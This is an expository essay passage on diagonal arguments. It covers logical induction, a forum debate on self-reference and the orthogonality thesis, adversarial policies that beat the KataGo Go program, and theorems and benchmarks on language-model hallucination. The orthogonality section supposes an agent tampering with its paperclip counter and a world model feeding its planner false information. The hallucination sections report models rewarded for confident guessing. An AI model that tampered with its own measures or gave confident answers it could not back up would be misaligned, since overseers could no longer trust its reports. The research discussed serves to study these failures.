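A reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements can face a diagonal argument even without an opponent, because some of the statements may be about those probabilities. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that copes with such statements and treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 70%. The algorithm revises its prices every day so that no trader whose strategy a program can compute in polynomial time (roughly, in a manageable amount of time) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

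For each day n, the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence χₙ with

χₙ ↔ Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.8,

where Pₙ(χₙ) is the price of χₙ on day n. In words, χₙ is true if and only if its own price that day is below 80 cents. A price well below 80 cents would make the sentence true, and traders would profit by buying. A price well above 80 cents would make it false, and they would profit by selling. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that

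Pₙ(χₙ) → 0.8 as n grows.

The price comes so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on. The standard also requires a trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader therefore cannot jump from buying heavily to selling heavily at 80 cents, but must pass through a price at which it does nothing.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a perfect brain scanner asking how confident you are in the claim "At ten tomorrow morning, you will be less than 80% confident in this claim." Growing more confident in the claim gives you reason to doubt it, and growing less confident gives you reason to believe it, so your confidence hovers around 80%.

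The diagonal argument still applies. Each χₙ is either true or false, so a price of 80 cents is always wrong by some amount. Anyone with enough computing power to work out the exact price in advance could make money every day. But that takes more computing than the standard allows its traders, just as a program that defeats a predictor needs more time than the predictor. The paradox also causes only limited error. In a version with 50 cents in place of 80, the algorithm's logarithmic loss approaches one bit per sentence, the same as for tosses of a fair coin.

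The algorithm's handling of the halting problem is similarly modest. If someone can quickly generate a series of programs that all halt, the algorithm learns to predict by day n, with high probability, that the nth program halts, even if that program would take far longer to run. For a series of programs that never halt, it learns not to expect them to stop within any computable number of steps, even if no proof exists that they run forever, but it does not become certain that they never stop.

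Unlike a reflective oracle, logical induction is computable. Each day the algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one, then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing however the open questions turn out. But Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical". They do not give its running time, because this depends on the order in which it lists traders and candidate prices. They also prove that there is no computable rule for how long to wait for the price of a provable sentence to get close to a dollar. Such a rule would let a program decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do. The program would search for a proof while following the price, and if the price was still too low after the stated wait, it would conclude that no proof exists. The price of an unprovable sentence never approaches a dollar, so the program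 would always reach an answer.

### Goals that refer to the agent's own machinery

The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. Stuart Armstrong's version makes an exception for goals that "refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence". A 2023 forum post, *Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis*, argues that this exception covers every powerful agent that acts on the physical world, because such an agent is an important part of the world it is trying to change.

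The post describes an agent with three parts: a world model that predicts events, a value function that ranks outcomes, and a search function that looks for actions that lead to highly ranked outcomes. The world model improves by reducing its prediction errors. The post argues that if the world model were much more intelligent than the search function, it could feed the search function false information so that the agent's actions made the world fit the model's predictions. If the search function were much more intelligent, it could corrupt the world model so that everything seemed to be going well. A powerful agent's values must therefore include keeping its world model intact, so its goals are not independent of its intelligence.

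Several replies under the post show why this does not refute the thesis. According to one, the thesis is only that goals and intelligence can vary independently, not that every combination is stable or likely. According to another, an agent does not need a separate goal of keeping an accurate world model. An agent that wants to build a bridge already has a reason to understand rivers and steel, and to avoid damaging the model it plans with.

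A third reply concerns an agent that is supposed to make paperclips but tampers with its paperclip counter instead. If its goal was a high reading on the counter, it has achieved that goal, and its designers specified the wrong one. An agent could instead judge each plan by how many real paperclips its current world model predicts the plan will produce. It would reject tampering, because that model, which is still uncorrupted, predicts that tampering will produce very few.

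Other readers objected to treating the parts of one agent as rivals. To deceive the search function, the world model would need an accurate picture of the world, a goal of its own and a way to choose which falsehoods to supply. It would have to be a complete agent, and a designer has no reason to build a world model that way.

In the discussion, the post's author clarified that the claim was about which values a highly intelligent agent can keep, not how intelligent it can become. One reader had suggested that an agent whose goal referred to the agent itself could build a separate optimiser to pursue that goal, which would then refer to something other than the optimiser. The author answered that an optimiser serving the agent's values would refer back to the agent as well as to itself, so the references would still be circular. However, circular references do not necessarily produce a contradiction.

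A more serious difficulty, raised in a footnote to the post, is that the world model cannot fully predict what the search function will do, because the search function's choice depends on the prediction. One reply suggests using fixed-point theorems and logical induction. These show that a predictor can be part of what it predicts if it is allowed to answer in probabilities, but they do not yet provide a method that a real agent would have enough computing power to run.

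Some goals fall under Armstrong's exception. An agent that wanted above all to be unintelligent would have to give up its intelligence to succeed, and no program can achieve the goal of doing something other than what that program does. But these goals are exceptions because of their content, so a goal about paperclips does not become one merely because the agent pursuing it is part of the world.

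## Worst cases in trained systems: Go programs and language models

In matching pennies, an opponent who can run a player's deterministic program wins every round. Researchers have similarly attacked the best Go programs by training an opponent against one fixed program. These attacks usually succeed, and they revealed a real weakness that nobody had proved must exist. Other researchers have used a diagonal argument to conclude that language models will always state some falsehoods. Their theorem is correct, but it has little to do with the mistakes real models make.

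### Training an opponent against a frozen program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, a Go program published in 2019, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then examines possible continuations.

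Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest Go program available to the public. The training worked as follows:

1. The attacker starts with a random network and plays game after game against a frozen KataGo, which does not learn from the games.
2. The attacker learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
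3. When choosing a move, it runs KataGo's network to predict the replies. It can run the network on any position but cannot inspect its inner workings.
4. As the attacker improves, the researchers replace KataGo with a later version or let it search further.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and trained a new attacker.

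The second attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually rates its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search helps KataGo, but not enough:

| Positions KataGo examines per move | Games the attacker wins |
|---|---|
| None beyond the current one | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
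| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move. When it examines 10 million, a single move takes over an hour on a good home computer. Training the attacker took 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

People can copy the strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional almost certainly beat anyone. Other players have since used the strategy against several other leading programs.

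### How close this comes to a diagonal construction

As in a diagonal construction, the researchers built the attacker to defeat one fixed program, KataGo, and used KataGo to build it. The attacker loses to amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo.

However, no theorem guaranteed that the attack would work. Unlike matching pennies, Go has a safe deterministic strategy. It is a finite game without chance or hidden information, so under scoring rules that exclude draws, one side can always win with perfect play. A program that played that side perfectly would win even if its opponent knew all its moves in advance. Wang and colleagues were sure that KataGo had weak spots, because perfect play in Go is far too hard to compute. But they could not infer from this that they would find a weak spot with little computation, or that such a poor player could exploit it.

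The attacker also needs much less computation than a diagonal opponent would. To contradict KataGo's every move, an opponent would have to repeat KataGo's whole search and then do more work. Wang and colleagues tried a version of the attacker that repeats the search, which multiplies its computation by the number of positions KataGo examines. Repeating the search raised the first attacker's win rate from 15% to 88% when KataGo examined eight positions per move. But the second attacker usually won without repeating the search. It predicted KataGo's moves as if KataGo did no searching, and it examined only 600 positions per move, even when KataGo examined 10 million.

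A third difference is that the weakness is not unique to KataGo, whereas an environment built by diagonalization against one program may be harmless to every other. Without any retraining, the second attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs would normally win almost no games against such programs.

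### Three defences and their replacements

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contained such rings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each defended program.

After the extra practice, the original attacker no longer won any games. But further training raised its win rate from 0% to 92%, using only 8% of the computing that had gone into the defence. Even when a May 2024 version of KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move, an attacker that used rings still won 56% of games. Another attacker found a new way to get KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, after which the rule against repeating a position stops KataGo from recapturing.

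For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo until it could beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat the attackers from earlier rounds almost every time, but the last attacker won up to 90% of games against it, and 42% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Training the last attacker took 26% as much computing as training the final KataGo.

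The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo's network processes the board in small neighbourhoods and combines the results, so it might have trouble recognising a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a strong Go program on a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. A new attacker beat this program in 78% of games, again using rings, although the program examined 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program only faces an opponent that chooses moves the same way it does.

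These defences did make attacks harder. One attacker, trained separately against the program from the arms race, won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any particular attack takes little compute, and they suggest that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe.

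This resembles the mechanist's attempts to repair a machine by adding its Gödel sentence as an axiom, since each repaired version had a new weakness. Gödel's theorem guarantees that the mechanist will never finish, but nothing guarantees that every repaired Go program will have a new weakness, and people can easily teach a beginner to avoid losing a ring of stones.

Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting the program keep learning while attackers train against it. This could help in Go, because these attackers need to train for a long time against a program that doesn't change. Learning does not help against the left-right environment, which runs the agent's learning rule along with the rest of its program.

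### A truth function that contradicts every model

Language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, called hallucinations. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, used a diagonal argument to conclude that nobody can eliminate them.

They treat a model as a program that gives one answer to every question, and the truth as a function f that assigns each question its only correct answer. Training changes a model, so they count each stage of training as a separate model. List all the models in some class as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Then define

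f(sᵢ) = the first answer that none of h₀, ..., hᵢ gives to sᵢ.

If the possible answers are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, the start of the list might look like this:

| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| h₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| h₂ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| h₃ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Correct answer f | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Model hₖ is wrong about sₖ and every later question. For example, h₁ is right about s₀ but wrong from s₁ on. If a program can list the models, f is computable, because another program can run the first i + 1 models on sᵢ and pick an answer that none of them gave. The theorem also applies to a single model if the list consists of that model at successive stages of training. The function f is then built like Putnam's sequence, with answers in place of digits.

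Xu and colleagues' theorem does not imply that real models must hallucinate too, although they infer this on the grounds that their formal world is part of the real one. The theorem finds a function f for each list of models, and f depends on those models' answers. If s₀ is a request for the capital of France and h₀ answers "Paris", then the correct answer under f is something other than Paris. Real facts do not depend on models' answers in this way. And if the truth is a fixed computable function, at least one program computes it and so answers every question correctly.

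One can also construct a single f on which every computable model is wrong infinitely often. This f is not computable, because a program that computed it would be a model that is never wrong.

Xu and colleagues also describe tasks that are hard regardless of how the model answers. Listing every string of n letters, each *a* or *b*, takes at least 2ⁿ steps, or about a trillion when n = 40. A model with a realistic time limit cannot finish, but it can decline to try. They accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that the theorem does not apply to a model that gets information about the truth from a source other than its training examples, such as a database.

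### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but deny that it explains any practical problem. They argue that an infinite set of questions can be very unlikely to come up. Suppose people ask question number n with probability 1/2ⁿ, starting from n = 1. A model that answers the first 20 questions correctly and all the others incorrectly then makes, on average, less than one error per million questions asked.

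They prove that a suitable training method can make errors as rare as one likes. The result holds for every truth function, computable or not, and for every probability distribution over questions. It requires enough training examples, all correct and drawn from the same distribution as the later questions. The method in the proof memorises every example and gives an empty answer to any other question. Very long questions are rare and there are only finitely many short ones, so after enough examples the method has seen nearly every question likely to come up.

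This could take an enormous number of examples. With 26 letters and a space, about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters are possible. Suzuki and colleagues use a no-free-lunch theorem to show that, without assumptions about language, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with length for any training method. They don't present memorising as a practical method. They argue that if hallucinations are common, the cause must be the data or the training method, not the diagonal argument. That seems right, although it offers little reassurance about any particular model.

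The guarantee also doesn't cover questions that somebody has picked to cause errors. Dangerous rings would rarely appear in KataGo's ordinary games, but the attacker steers almost every game towards one. Similarly, someone who searches for questions that a language model gets wrong could find them often, even if they almost never come up in normal use.

### Why language models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a statistical explanation of hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Developers first train a base model to imitate a large body of text, then train it further to be an assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage causes errors even if all the text is true, and that the second often fails to remove them because it rewards guessing.

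Their theorem about base models connects producing true statements with recognising them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are random members of E. Use the base model as a judge that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in E. If the judge is wrong about a fraction m of the items, the model's own rate of error satisfies

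error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the difference between how often the model produces statements the judge accepts and how often the training text contains them. δ should be small after the first stage, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would make the model imitate the text better.

*Proof.* Let a be the fraction of errors that the judge accepts and b the fraction of the true items that it rejects, so that 2m = a + b. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model produces accepted errors with a total probability of at least a. It also produces rejected statements with a total probability of at least b − δ. Each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones contribute at most |V|/|E|, and the rejected errors contribute at least b − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding the probabilities of accepted and rejected errors gives the bound.

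The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and other people's birthdays don't help to identify the right one. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts seen exactly once can be used to estimate how many the model has never seen, a method due to Turing. With a billion training examples, the theorem's correction terms, apart from δ, lower the bound by only about one percentage point.

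An earlier version of this result, by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, used a looser definition of error. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, under that definition a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

Unlike Xu and colleagues, Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A system with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never be wrong. It would avoid errors by not trying to imitate ordinary text. In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Karpowicz (2025) proves another conditional limit, without a diagonal argument. It applies to questions on which different parts of a model compete over the same fact. The combined answer there can be more confident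 than the parts justify, but it may still be true.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after the second stage because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

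Unlike in the left-right environment, the content of the goal matters here, because the best policy depends on what counts as success. A system built to maximise its number of correct answers should guess when unsure, however accurately it can estimate its chances of being right.

### From 4% to 59%

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its test, which consists of 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models cannot look anything up, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The firm defines the hallucination rate as

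wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted).

The rate therefore covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and it rises with wrong answers but not with responses such as "I don't know."

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists 4% as the lowest rate on the new version, for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort in November, when the firm published *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

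A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, 79%, and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore gets about 12% of all questions wrong, more than half of those it does not answer correctly. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. When the test began in 2025 with 36 models, such a model would have ranked fourth on the net score, because only three of the real models gave more right answers than wrong ones.

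The theorem of Xu and colleagues does not predict the 4% or the 59%. It applies to all these models, so it cannot explain why they differ. It guarantees errors only relative to a truth function constructed from the models' own answers, whereas the test has a finite list of questions with answers fixed in advance. A table of those answers would score 100%. The theorem also allows a model to refuse any number of questions, and the hallucination rate depends largely on how often a model refuses when it lacks the answer.

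The bound that Kalai and colleagues proved doesn't predict these figures either, because it concerns base models, and these models were trained further. Their account of guessing as a habit that training can strengthen or weaken fits the measurements better. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The diagonal argument applies equally to both models, so some change in design or training must have caused the improvement, though the test can't show which one.
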